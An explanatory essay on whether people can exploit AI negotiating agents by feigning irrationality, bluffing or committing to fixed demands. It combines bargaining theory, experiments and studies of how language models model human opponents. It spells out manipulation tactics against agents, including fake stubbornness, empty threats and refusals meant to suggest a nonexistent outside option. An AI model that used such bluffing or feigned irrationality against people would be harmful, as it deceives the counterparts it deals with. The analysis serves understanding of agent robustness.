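# Human exploitation of AI agents that expect rational counterparts

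## The claim and the bargaining ideas behind it

A language-model agent is a large language model that negotiates for itself or for a principal (the person or firm it acts for). Suppose a manufacturer uses one to buy a part from a human seller. The seller could get 500 from another customer, and the manufacturer could buy the same part elsewhere for 600. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they have 100 to divide. The seller writes "80 of the 100 or no deal", meaning a price of 580, and refuses to discuss it. The agent can accept the remaining 20 for its principal, make a counteroffer, or walk away.

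The best choice for an agent bargaining with a seller depends on what the seller will do next, which the agent has to guess. The claim is that people can profit from that guess by seeming irrational, making threats they would not carry out, or refusing to change their offer, and that the agent gives way because it assumes they are maximising their payoffs.

Companies already use software to bargain with people. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, list three cases: Walmart's chatbots negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, a bot called Nibble haggles with customers of the fashion retailer ASOS, and the Chinese second-hand market Xianyu has an agent that bargains in deals between buyers and sellers. They describe only the Xianyu agent as running on a large language model, which matters because an older scripted bot may have quite different weaknesses.

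In the component example, the seller is the agent's counterpart, meaning the other party in the negotiation, whether human or machine. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Here, the seller can sell elsewhere for 500 and the manufacturer can buy elsewhere for 600. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal over its outside option, so at a price of 580 the seller's surplus is 80 and the manufacturer's is 20. A rational counterpart always picks whatever gives it the highest expected payoff from that point on, so it never accepts a loss merely to punish or to keep a promise. This is a narrow meaning of "rational", and many sensible people don't meet it.

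### Four links

The claim is really a chain, and it needs all four of these to hold:

1. Expectation: the agent expects a rational counterpart. (An agent "expects" something, in this sense, if its stated reasoning or its pattern of offers fits that prediction.)
2. Departure: the person does not behave like a rational counterpart, or seems not to.
3. Concession: the agent gives the person more because of it.
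4. Profit: what the person gains this way exceeds what he loses on deals that fall through.

Evidence for one link may not support the others. An experiment in which an agent concedes to a stubborn buyer supports the concession link, but the agent may have conceded because it was built to be agreeable, without any view about whether the buyer was rational.

People tend to skip the question of profit, which is easy to quantify. Suppose a seller can get an even split of 50 nearly every time through ordinary bargaining. An ultimatum for 80 brings 80 if it works and nothing if it fails, so it must work more than five times in eight to beat the even split. If it works nine times in ten, the seller averages 72, which is 22 more than ordinary bargaining brings. This margin is called exploitability, and it measures how much more a counterpart can earn by tailoring its play to an agent's habits than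 by ordinary play.

### Why a rational responder takes anything

The usual model for a final demand is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share; if not, both get nothing. In symbols, the proposer offers *y* out of a total *p*, and the responder answers with δ = 1 (yes) or δ = 0 (no). The proposer then gets δ(*p* − *y*) and the responder gets δ*y*.

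Backward induction means reasoning from the last decision to the first. The responder decides last. For any positive offer *y*, the responder gets *y* by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so a rational responder accepts. The proposer can work this out in advance, and so offers the smallest positive amount possible.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out, however, that every possible division is an equilibrium of this game in the basic sense that neither player gains by changing plans alone. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under 80, and the proposer offers exactly 80. The proposer cannot do better, since offering 79 would bring nothing, and the responder cannot do better either. The seller's ultimatum is therefore an equilibrium, as long as the agent believes the seller would refuse a lower offer.

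Theorists rule out such equilibria with a stricter requirement called subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced. Each player's plan must be the best one at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. "Refuse anything under 80" fails this requirement because a responder who is offered 79 loses 79 by refusing. A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after it was ignored, so in money terms this threat is not credible.

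So the outcome depends on who makes the last offer. If the seller's message is final, the seller is the proposer, and an agent that cares only about money takes the 20, and would have taken 1, whatever it thinks of the seller's character. But if the agent can still make a last offer, the seller is the responder, and an agent that expects a rational counterpart should treat "80 or no deal" as an empty threat and offer next to nothing.

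Real negotiations usually go back and forth. The standard model for this is the alternating-offer game, in which the players take turns to propose a split and delay makes a deal worth less to both. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a version with no final round and found that rational players agree at once, on a split that depends on their relative patience. With a fixed number of rounds, one can calculate the solution by hand. Fu and colleagues used a three-stage version with 100 points, in which the first player's points keep 60% of their value from one stage to the next and the second player's keep 40%. The first player proposes in stages one and three, and the second player proposes in stage two.

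Rational players work backward from the last stage. In stage three, the first player can offer almost nothing and keep 100 points. At stage two, the prospect of those 100 points is worth 60 to the first player, so the second player has to offer 60 and keeps 40. At stage one, the prospect of those 40 points is worth 16 to the second player. The first player therefore opens by offering 16 and keeping 84, and the second player accepts, which ends the game.

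### What people do instead

Almost nobody plays this way. When Fu and colleagues had 26 participants at the University of Osaka play that game against one another in March 2026, the average opening offer was 41.7, and none of the 130 opening offers was as low as 16. Responders refused 15 of them. In 11 of those cases, the responder's counteroffer would have left them with less, after the cost of delay, than the offer they had refused.

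The ultimatum game has a much longer experimental record, which shows the same pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% of the money and an average refusal rate of 16.2%. Offers varied between experiments, with a mean of 26% in one in Peru and 51% in one in Japan. Güth and Kocher put the typical offer at 40–50%, which responders almost always accept, while acceptance falls towards zero once offers drop below 20%. They add that, given how people respond, a proposer earns the most by offering an even split or around 40%.

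Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment with 100 rounds and changing partners, in which players quickly converged on equal shares rather than the answer that backward reasoning gives. In another experiment, on alternating offers, researchers tracked which information participants looked up on screen. Participants made their early offers without checking how much money the later rounds would hold, which they would need to know to reason backwards.

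Proposers seem to share partly because they fear a refusal. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* compared 96 ultimatum results with 144 results from the dictator game, where the recipient has no power to refuse. The average offer was 41.5% in the first and 25.3% in the second. (The gap was wide in rich countries. In the least developed ones it was small enough to be chance.)

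Whether refusing money is irrational depends on what one thinks people want. Responders compare their share with the proposer's. Güth and Kocher conclude that the experiments refute the idea that people care only about their own money, but not a broader kind of rationality that allows for emotions and concern about fairness. Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, went further and argued from four experiments that self-interest is very much present in both sides' play. A responder who would rather get nothing than be treated with contempt is choosing what he prefers, and his threat to refuse 10 is credible, even though it looks empty to anyone who counts only the money.

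The stakes in these experiments were small, though, with a median sum of 10 dollars in the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues. Larger sums barely changed the share that proposers offered (by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in the data), but responders refused less often. A supplier with a year's contract at stake may accept an insulting offer that a student splitting ten dollars would refuse.

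### What this does to the claim

Some language models reason in the textbook way. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six of them play the ultimatum game. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, justified one of its offers with "Since the responder is rational, they should accept any amount > 0", and the lowest share it said it would accept itself averaged 0.23%. Other models answered very differently; Mistral 7B, an older and much smaller model, required about 47%. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced the offer.

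If the stated thresholds are accurate and the seller's demand for 80 is truly final, it would fail more often than it worked against human buyers, because most people refuse 20% or less. The seller would average under 40. GPT-5 mini's threshold implies that it would accept every time. This large difference comes from the model's own willingness to take small amounts, not from what it expects of the seller.

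Now suppose the agent makes the final offer. Its best response is the action that pays most given what it expects the counterpart to do. If it expects a rational seller, that means offering next to nothing. A real person will probably refuse, in which case both sides lose and the seller has gained nothing from being misjudged. If the agent learns from this and models the seller realistically, its best response rises to 40 or 50, but not to 80, because the evidence of how people bargain makes it believable that a person would refuse 15 but gives no reason to believe that a person would refuse 50.

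An agent with the last word therefore needs some further reason to concede 80. It may come to suspect that the seller is an obstinate type, a bargainer who always makes the same demand and never accepts less, even at a loss to itself. The probability the agent assigns to this, given the seller's conduct so far, is the seller's reputation, and formal models show how a small suspicion can lead to a large concession. Alternatively, the agent may continue to assume that the seller is rational and draw the wrong conclusion. A rational seller would turn down 550 only if another customer were offering more, so the agent infers a strong outside option that doesn't exist. In this case the agent concedes because it expects rationality, as the strict form of the claim requires.

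### Three tactics that look alike

"80 of the 100 or no deal" can be any of three things, and they fail in different ways.

The seller may be holding out, meaning that he will in fact take nothing less than the price he named. He may have made a commitment, which means giving up, or seeming to give up, the freedom to change his demand later. For example, he might send a final price and log off, or say that head office sets the price and he has no authority to change it. He can hold out without lying or showing temper, but the deal collapses if the agent doesn't yield.

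He may instead be making a threat he would not carry out. If the agent turned him down, he would come back and take 30. Such a bluff loses few deals because the seller can back down. But backing down reveals the bluff, and an agent that remembers it will not believe him next time. Whether the bluff works depends largely on the agent's credulity, its tendency to accept a counterpart's unverified statements as true.

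A person who feigns irrationality tries to distort the agent's whole picture of him. The seller rants, insists that he would rather scrap the stock than sell at 570, or gives reasons unrelated to the price, so that the agent thinks he doesn't weigh payoffs at all. He may do this to support a bluff, or to convince the agent of a demand he really will stick to. A person who turns down 15 because the offer disgusts him is not using a tactic, although the agent receives the same words.

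An observer often can't tell holding out from bluffing either while the agent keeps giving in. The transcripts are identical until the agent refuses and the seller has to choose between walking away and coming back. An experiment that stops at the first concession can measure how much the seller gained from the demand, but it can't show whether the threat behind it was empty.

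## Why seeming irrational can pay against a rational opponent

The claim as people usually put it has a problem, because expecting a rational counterpart protects an agent against a bluff. An agent that is certain the seller is rational, and can still make an offer of its own, treats "80 of the 100 or no deal" as an empty threat. If the seller was bluffing, he comes back and takes what the agent offers.

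An agent that is certain no seller is obstinate also loses every deal with the sellers who really will walk away, along with the 20 it could have gained from each. It doesn't learn from these losses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a measure of how well the evidence fits, so a probability of zero stays zero. The agent can see a seller refuse 50 a hundred times and still give obstinacy no chance. These losses aren't exploitation, however, because the stubborn seller earns nothing from a lost deal.

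A bluff therefore works only if the agent thinks the seller might be obstinate. In the simplest case, the agent decides once whether to accept 20 or hold out for 50. If it holds out, a flexible seller gives way and the agent gets 50, but an obstinate one leaves and the agent gets nothing. If the chance that the seller is obstinate is *z*, holding out is worth 50(1 − *z*) on average, so accepting 20 is better when *z* is above 0.6. A smaller demand requires less suspicion. If the seller asks for 60, leaving the agent 40, accepting is better when *z* is above 0.2.

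Whatever probability particular models assign, 0.6 is high for a stranger. From the 1950s on, economists found several ways for a bargainer to win the concession at a much lower probability.

### Making an empty threat real

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, was a graduate student when it struck him that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He had been reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. Over the next five years, he worked in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of this idea.

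Suppose the seller signs a contract with a third party under which he forfeits 60 if he sells below 580. Before he signed, a price of 550 left him 50 better off than no deal. Now it leaves him 10 worse off, so he would refuse it, and an agent that has seen the contract should expect him to. The seller is still rational, but he has changed his payoffs so that carrying out the threat is his best option, and the agent's belief in his rationality now helps him.

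The seller has to commit first, though, and the agent has to see the contract and believe it is genuine. If the agent's principal has already bound it to pay no more than 550, the two commitments are incompatible and there is no deal. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a formal model on Schelling's idea. In the model, a bargainer's power to commit comes from what they would lose by backing down, which depends on what each side has demanded.

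Schelling also noticed that someone who doesn't weigh consequences may get the same advantage without effort. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) quotes his remark that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". His examples were an anarchist fanatic and mental patients, whose threats of suicide are credible enough that other people give in to them. A seller who threatens to throw away a sale worth 50 to him makes a much milder threat of the same kind. The phrase "the rationality of irrationality" refers to this idea that it can be in a person's interest to lack, or to seem to lack, the ability to act in his own interest.

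Daniel Ellsberg, the strategic analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, took this further in public lectures in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) uses a small game in which a victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the answer or punishes it. Because punishing also hurts the threatener, the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit (as the seller did with his contract), make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. A threatener who appears irrational might actually be so, as with Hitler.

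Ellsberg's later lecture "The Political Uses of Madness", as McManus describes it, dealt with the appearance of irrationality. Ellsberg separated two things that people lump together as madness, unpredictability and abnormal payoffs. A blackmailer is unpredictable if the victim thinks there is at least a 1% chance that he will do any given thing. A blackmailer with abnormal payoffs is consistent and calculates perfectly well, but he may be indifferent to the costs of a war or unwilling to accept anything short of total victory. A seller who will never go below 580 has abnormal payoffs, while one who might scrap the stock or sell it for 510, depending on his mood, is unpredictable.

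A 1% chance can be enough when punishment would be far worse than complying. The victim should comply if the chance of punishment is greater than the loss from complying divided by the loss from being punished, with both losses measured against resisting and going unpunished. The agent buying a part loses 30 by complying (it gets 20 instead of 50) and 50 by being punished, so the threshold is again 0.6. If a country loses 1 by complying and 200 in a nuclear war, the threshold is 0.005. A faint suspicion of madness could therefore decide a nuclear crisis but make no difference to the purchase of a component, where the worst the seller can do is leave.

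Ellsberg wasn't recommending any of this. He told McManus that he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

### How a small suspicion grows

In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that even a small suspicion that a player is irrational can be enough to deter opponents if the game lasts long enough. They studied a puzzle called the chain-store paradox. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would cost the store more than sharing the market, so a rational store shares in the last town. Nothing it does in the second-to-last town can change that, so it shares there too. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier town, a method called backward induction, leads to the odd conclusion that the store never fights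 anyone.

Now suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is a type that always fights. A rational store has good reason to fight the early rivals, because sharing the market once would show the others that it isn't that type. The rivals can work this out, so the threat to fight is credible in a long series of towns, even though it would be empty in a single town. Most rivals therefore stay away, and the store seldom has to fight.

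A seller who deals with one firm's agent many times can gain by refusing a profitable offer. Refusing 50 today costs him 50, but if the refusal brings him 80 instead of 50 in each of the next two deals, he is 10 ahead. So even a rational seller will sometimes turn down money, and an agent that expects a rational seller can't conclude that he will take whatever it offers. But if the agent keeps no record of him between negotiations, refusing one offer can't build a reputation that helps him in later deals.

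Roger Myerson applied the idea to the offers within one negotiation in a 1991 textbook, and *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) describes his result. One side, here the agent, is known to be flexible. The seller is probably flexible too, but there is some chance that he is an obstinate type who always demands 80. The two take turns making offers. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the agent concedes the full 80 without delay, however small the initial chance that the seller is obstinate, as long as it is not zero.

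The agent should hold out only if it expects a flexible seller to give in soon. Each refusal makes the seller look more likely to be obstinate, so at some point the agent would give up. A flexible seller close to that point won't give in, because he is about to get 80. The agent therefore gains nothing by waiting through that last stretch and should give up sooner. The same argument applies to the stretch before, and so on back to the start. When offers are seconds apart, as they can be in a chat window, the seller hardly has to wait.

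This is very far from the threshold of 0.6 because the flexible seller behaves differently. In the one-decision case, he gave in as soon as the agent refused. In Myerson's game he copies the obstinate type, so an agent that holds out doesn't get its 50 from him either. The agent has to consider the chance that the seller will keep refusing, which can be much higher than the chance that he is really obstinate.

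Myerson's result also supports the strict form of the claim, that the agent concedes *because* it expects rationality. His argument adapts the Coase conjecture, in which a seller makes repeated offers to a buyer who may place a high or low value on the goods. If the offers come quickly enough, they agree almost at once at the lowest value the buyer might have. With the roles swapped, the agent is buying from a seller whose other customer might be offering 500 or 580. The agent ends up paying about 580 even if the true figure is 500, because it can't stop itself from raising its offer and the seller can wait for it to do so. The agent never doubts that the seller is rational. It is unsure only of his outside option, but it concedes just as it would to a seller it suspected of being obstinate. An observer who sees only the offers can't tell whether the agent doubted the seller's rationality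 or was unsure of his outside option.

### When both sides might be stubborn

Myerson assumed that the agent could not be obstinate. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled bargaining in which either side might be obstinate, and their model has become the standard one for this kind of bargaining.

Two sides divide a surplus of 1. They open with demands *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, which add up to more than 1. Each side has some known probability of being an obstinate type, and a delayed deal loses value at a discount rate *r*. Abreu and Gul show that after the opening demands, the negotiation becomes a war of attrition, in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's in full. When offers are frequent, neither side makes small concessions, because a side that makes one reveals that it is flexible and then faces an opponent who may not be, which is the weak position in Myerson's game.

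To find how fast each side gives in, put numbers on it. The person demands 0.8 and the agent demands 0.5, and both have a discount rate of 0.1 a day. Consider the agent's choice between giving in now and waiting a little:

- If it gives in, it gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Waiting costs it a tenth of that for each day, or 0.02.
- If the person gives in while it waits, it gets 0.5 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.3.
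- The two balance if the person gives in at a rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.067 a day.

They have to balance. If the person gave in any faster, the agent would never concede, and the person would then have no reason to hold out. If he gave in more slowly, the agent would concede straight away. In general, party *i* gives in at the rate

λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ − 1).

The top of the fraction is what the other party, *j*, loses by waiting a day, and the bottom is what *j* gains if *i* gives in. The same calculation for the agent's rate gives 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.167 a day. The person gives in more slowly because his demand leaves the agent so little that it loses almost nothing by waiting.

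This is bad for the person. Only flexible bargainers give in, so each day a side holds out makes it more likely that the side is obstinate, and a side that gives in at a slower rate builds this reputation more slowly. If a side starts with a probability *z* of being obstinate, and there is no concession at the outset, its reputation reaches certainty at time *T* = −ln(*z*)/λ. If the person and the agent each start with a 0.1 chance of being obstinate, the agent's reputation reaches certainty in 13.8 days and the person's in 34.5.

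In equilibrium, both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If the agent's reached certainty on day 13.8 while the person's was still about 0.25, a flexible person would then give in for sure. The agent would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the steady rate above. So the weaker side, whose reputation would otherwise reach certainty later, has to catch up by giving in at the very start with some probability. According to Levin's lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), the weaker side *i* concedes at once with probability 1 − *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ^(−λᵢ/λⱼ). With equal chances of 0.1, the person is the weaker side and gives in at once about 75% of the time. If he doesn't, his reputation jumps from 0.1 to about 0.4, which is enough for both reputations to reach certainty together.

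If the agent's chance of being obstinate is reduced to 0.001 and nothing about the person changes, the agent would need 41.4 days to build its reputation, while the person would need 34.5. The agent therefore becomes the weaker side. The ratio of the agent's rate to the person's is 2.5, so the agent gives in at once with probability 1 − 0.001 × 0.1^(−2.5), or about 0.68.

| Chance that the agent is obstinate | Who gives in at once, and how often | Flexible person's average share | Flexible agent's average share |
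|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Person, 75% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.003 | Neither (break-even) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | Agent, 68% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | Agent, 97% | 0.79 | 0.20 |

In every row, the person makes the same demand, is equally patient and has the same 0.1 chance of being obstinate. Only his estimate of the agent's chance of being obstinate changes. The agent does worse because he knows it is flexible. Abreu and Gul prove that as the agent's chance of being obstinate goes to zero, the other side gets the greediest demand that any of its own obstinate types would make. The agent breaks even when its chance of being obstinate is about 1 in 316, so even rare random refusals might help an agent that bargains with many people over a long time.

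The agent averages only 0.20 here even though it makes no mistake. It knows exactly how likely the person is to be obstinate and that a flexible person will pretend to be. Conceding to a stubborn demand therefore doesn't prove that the agent misjudged the person.

Demanding more also weakens the person's position in this model. If both sides have the same tiny chance of being obstinate, a person who demands 0.8 against an agent's 0.5 almost always has to back down at once. If bargainers can choose from a wide range of demands, they divide the surplus according to patience, so equally patient sides get half each. Patience can also substitute for reputation. If the person's discount rate were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the agent would be the weaker side even if both sides had a 0.1 chance of being obstinate, and it would again give in at once 68% of the time.

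If both sides play tough, they lose much of the surplus to delay. In a perfectly symmetrical contest where each demands 0.8 of the surplus, neither side has to give in at the start, a flexible bargainer averages 0.2, and delay wastes more than 0.6.

The model simplifies stubbornness by assuming that an obstinate type accepts nothing below his demand, whereas many real sellers ask for 80 and would settle for 65. Abreu and Gul concede that with types like these, the result may again depend on who offers what and when. Their bargainers also never leave, but a seller who writes "or no deal" is threatening to. In a related model in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, some obstinate types carry out such threats, and flexible bargainers can imitate them. Letting one side set a deadline removes the waste and shifts bargaining power towards whoever can influence the deadline.

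### People in the laboratory

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into Abreu and Gul's game and had participants play it. The other participants imitated those types, though some instead opened with a demand that already gave the obstinate side what it wanted. This behavior roughly matched the theory, but participants made aggressive demands more often than it predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer.

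This supports the idea that people will feign stubbornness when they know that some players really are stubborn. It is weaker evidence on whether feigning benefits them, because a long fight shrinks the value of whatever the winner gets. Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful when everyone understands the source of the obstinate play. A person facing an unfamiliar AI agent, or an agent facing an unknown person, may lack that understanding.

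People's willingness to feign stubbornness also seems to depend on what they know about their opponent. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran an experiment on the same model and found that men imitated obstinate types more than women did when participants didn't know one another's gender. The difference disappeared when they did know. People may therefore feign stubbornness more or less against a machine than against another person.

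### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Most of the evidence on feigned irrationality outside the laboratory comes from international relations. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything, including using nuclear weapons. He called this his Madman Theory and expected Ho Chi Minh to be begging for peace within days, but the war went on for years. McManus cites work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

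Three well-known failures don't settle the matter, since historians tend to study the dramatic cases. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) ran the first test on a large number of leaders, using news reports to measure how mad each one seemed. The article had a coding error, and the corrected results in McManus (2020) cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 military disputes.

McManus's results give the theory little support. Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness, especially a strong one. When a leader with a strong reputation started a dispute himself, the target was more likely to respond militarily. The target was less likely to respond only when the leader seemed slightly mad and his country held less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military power. These are correlations, and commentators may be quicker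 to call a leader mad if he already has many enemies. McManus controlled for recent disputes and used reputations from the year before, which reduces that problem but can't remove it.

McManus's explanation is that a threat contains a promise. "Give me this or I attack" also means "give me this and I won't". In a talk also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2025) argued that a reputation for madness makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. A country has no reason to give a madman anything if it expects him to attack regardless.

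That fits her earlier argument about which kind of madness helps most. McManus distinguishes between leaders who seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally and leaders who don't seem to weigh consequences at all. She also asks whether the madness appears to cover one issue or everything. In her view, a leader has the best prospects when he is extreme about a single issue, as Hitler at first seemed to be about uniting German nationals during the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. An opponent can then believe that conceding on that issue will satisfy him. She uses four historical cases to make the argument plausible but doesn't claim they prove it.

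A seller has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose he rants so much that the agent thinks there is only an 80% chance he will honour a deal at 580. Accepting his terms is now worth 16 to the agent instead of 20, and in the one-decision case the chance that he is obstinate has to exceed 0.68 before the agent should give in. He would do better to seem unreasonable about the price but reliable about everything else. He can also sign a contract that courts will enforce, which gives the agent an assurance that a mad leader can't give, so seeming mad may harm a seller less than it harmed those leaders.

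## What language models assume about human opponents

The theory of bluffing and reputation doesn't specify what language models assume about people. Evidence on this comes from guessing games, predictions of people's choices, and offers that a person could refuse. The evidence is mixed, partly because "rational" means something different in each setting.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the most common test, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, and one more step gives 15. If everyone is rational, knows that everyone else is, and so on, the only rational choice is 0. Economists call the number of steps a player takes their depth of reasoning.

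A player's guess therefore shows what they expect of the others. A player who guesses 0 expects everyone to carry the reasoning through to 0, while one who guesses 20 expects an average of 30.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the game in October 2025. Kim told each model that it was playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you", and ran each version 50 times per model, for a total of 4,200 trials. The guesses of 21 models clearly depended on the opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, whether or not the prompt added "like you".

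GPT-5's median guess was 21.8 against humans and 0 against other AIs, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had medians of 20 and 9. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller, did not consistently guess differently against humans and AIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 against everyone, as if ignoring the other players, and GPT-4.1 nano usually guessed 0 against everyone.

So when a prompt says the opponents are human, most of these models expect a couple of steps of reasoning from them and no more. (People seem to make a similar distinction from the other side, as the title of *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) puts it.)

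Kim reads the result as evidence of self-awareness, which he defines as the capacity to reason differently about different types of opponent. The 21 models meet that definition, but the conclusion depends mostly on the definition. A model could produce the same guesses by recalling that people in published experiments guess well above 0 and that 0 is the textbook answer for perfect reasoners. The words "like you" are the only part of the experiment that refers to the model itself, and they lowered the models' median guesses by an average of just 1.15 points. Kim points out that twelve models were already at 0 and could not go lower. He also warns that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

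If anything, the models overestimated one another's rationality. The 28 models' guesses against other AIs averaged about 9, so a guess of about 6 would have won if they had played together. Twelve of the models usually guessed 0, which was too low.

Choosing a guess in this game also requires beliefs about the other players, whereas accepting a small final offer in bargaining does not. Someone who guesses 33 because he thinks everyone else picks at random is still a rational counterpart in the sense used here, since he chooses what pays most given his beliefs. A model could therefore guess 20 against people and still predict that they would accept an offer of one cent.

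### Is 20 a good guess?

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) ran similar games with five models from 2024 and 2025. Their prompts described the groups of people who had played in earlier experiments, so readers can compare the models' guesses with the guesses that would have beaten those groups. The table shows three groups whose target was two-thirds of the average guess. It gives the winning guess, which is two-thirds of the human average, and each model's average guess.

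| Opponents in the prompt | Human average | Winning guess | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

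Kim's median of 20 reflects a fairly realistic view of people. It would have been almost perfect against the economics students, a little low against the mixed undergraduates, and too high against the game theorists.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do, because the models' guesses were mostly below the human average. HSE University's announcement of the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that models often lose by playing "too smart". But a guess below the human average isn't a mistake, since the winning guess is always a third below that average. The models guessed below the winning guess in eight of the table's fifteen cases and above it in seven. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that guessed too low every time, and it comes closest to treating everyone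 as a perfect reasoner.

The models' guesses varied greatly with how the prompt described their opponents. Some prompts described opponents as having scored high or low on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how much people stop to think before they answer. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against high scorers and 27.9 against low scorers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 and 24.9. In a three-player version, all five models guessed higher when the prompt described the opponents as angry, with Claude Sonnet 4's average rising from 9.8 to 25.4.

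A single phrase describing the opponents changed the models' behavior a lot, which looks promising for someone who wants an agent to think him irrational. The researchers supplied that description, though, and the model had no reason to doubt it, whereas a seller who feigns a temper has to convince the agent. The prompts also described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so some of the change may come from the model acting like such a person itself.

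With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. None of the models' 500 explanations in the two-player games included this reasoning. GPT-4o's choices averaged 26 against a first-year economics student. People miss the best choice too, and only 10% of undergraduates in the original experiment chose 0.

### Predicting what people choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Kim's. They asked models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. Someone who maximises expected value multiplies each prize by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the gamble with the larger total. They had 9,831 of these problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and tested five models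 available in 2024.

When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought, its predictions of people's choices between gambles had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.) People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choices that maximise expected value, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked what proportion of people would choose each gamble.

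The effect disappeared when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and expected value fell to 0.28, below that of real people's choices. Its predictions also became less accurate, with their correlation with people's actual choices falling to 0.48. Liu and colleagues examined GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers and found that it often seemed to expect rational choices but in other cases ignored the probabilities. In another variation, they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

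A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from a person's choice to her preferences. If someone takes one candy, X, when she could have had two others instead, that suggests a liking for X more strongly than if X had been the only thing on offer. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers used the answers to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. GPT-4o's ranking, again with written reasoning, had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from a model of rational choice and 0.97 with people's ranking. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, its correlation with people's ranking fell to 0.87.

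The strict form of the claim depends on this kind of inference, because the agent must infer from the seller's refusal of 550 that he has a better offer elsewhere. GPT-4o made such inferences from choices almost exactly as people did, which suggests that a human buyer could be tricked in the same way. But a seller has a reason to mislead the buyer, while nobody in the candy experiment had a reason to mislead the observer. A buyer who keeps that in mind should infer less from the seller's refusal.

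Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves, so people may make part of the same error as the models. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the models' predictions with people's predictions for the same gambles.

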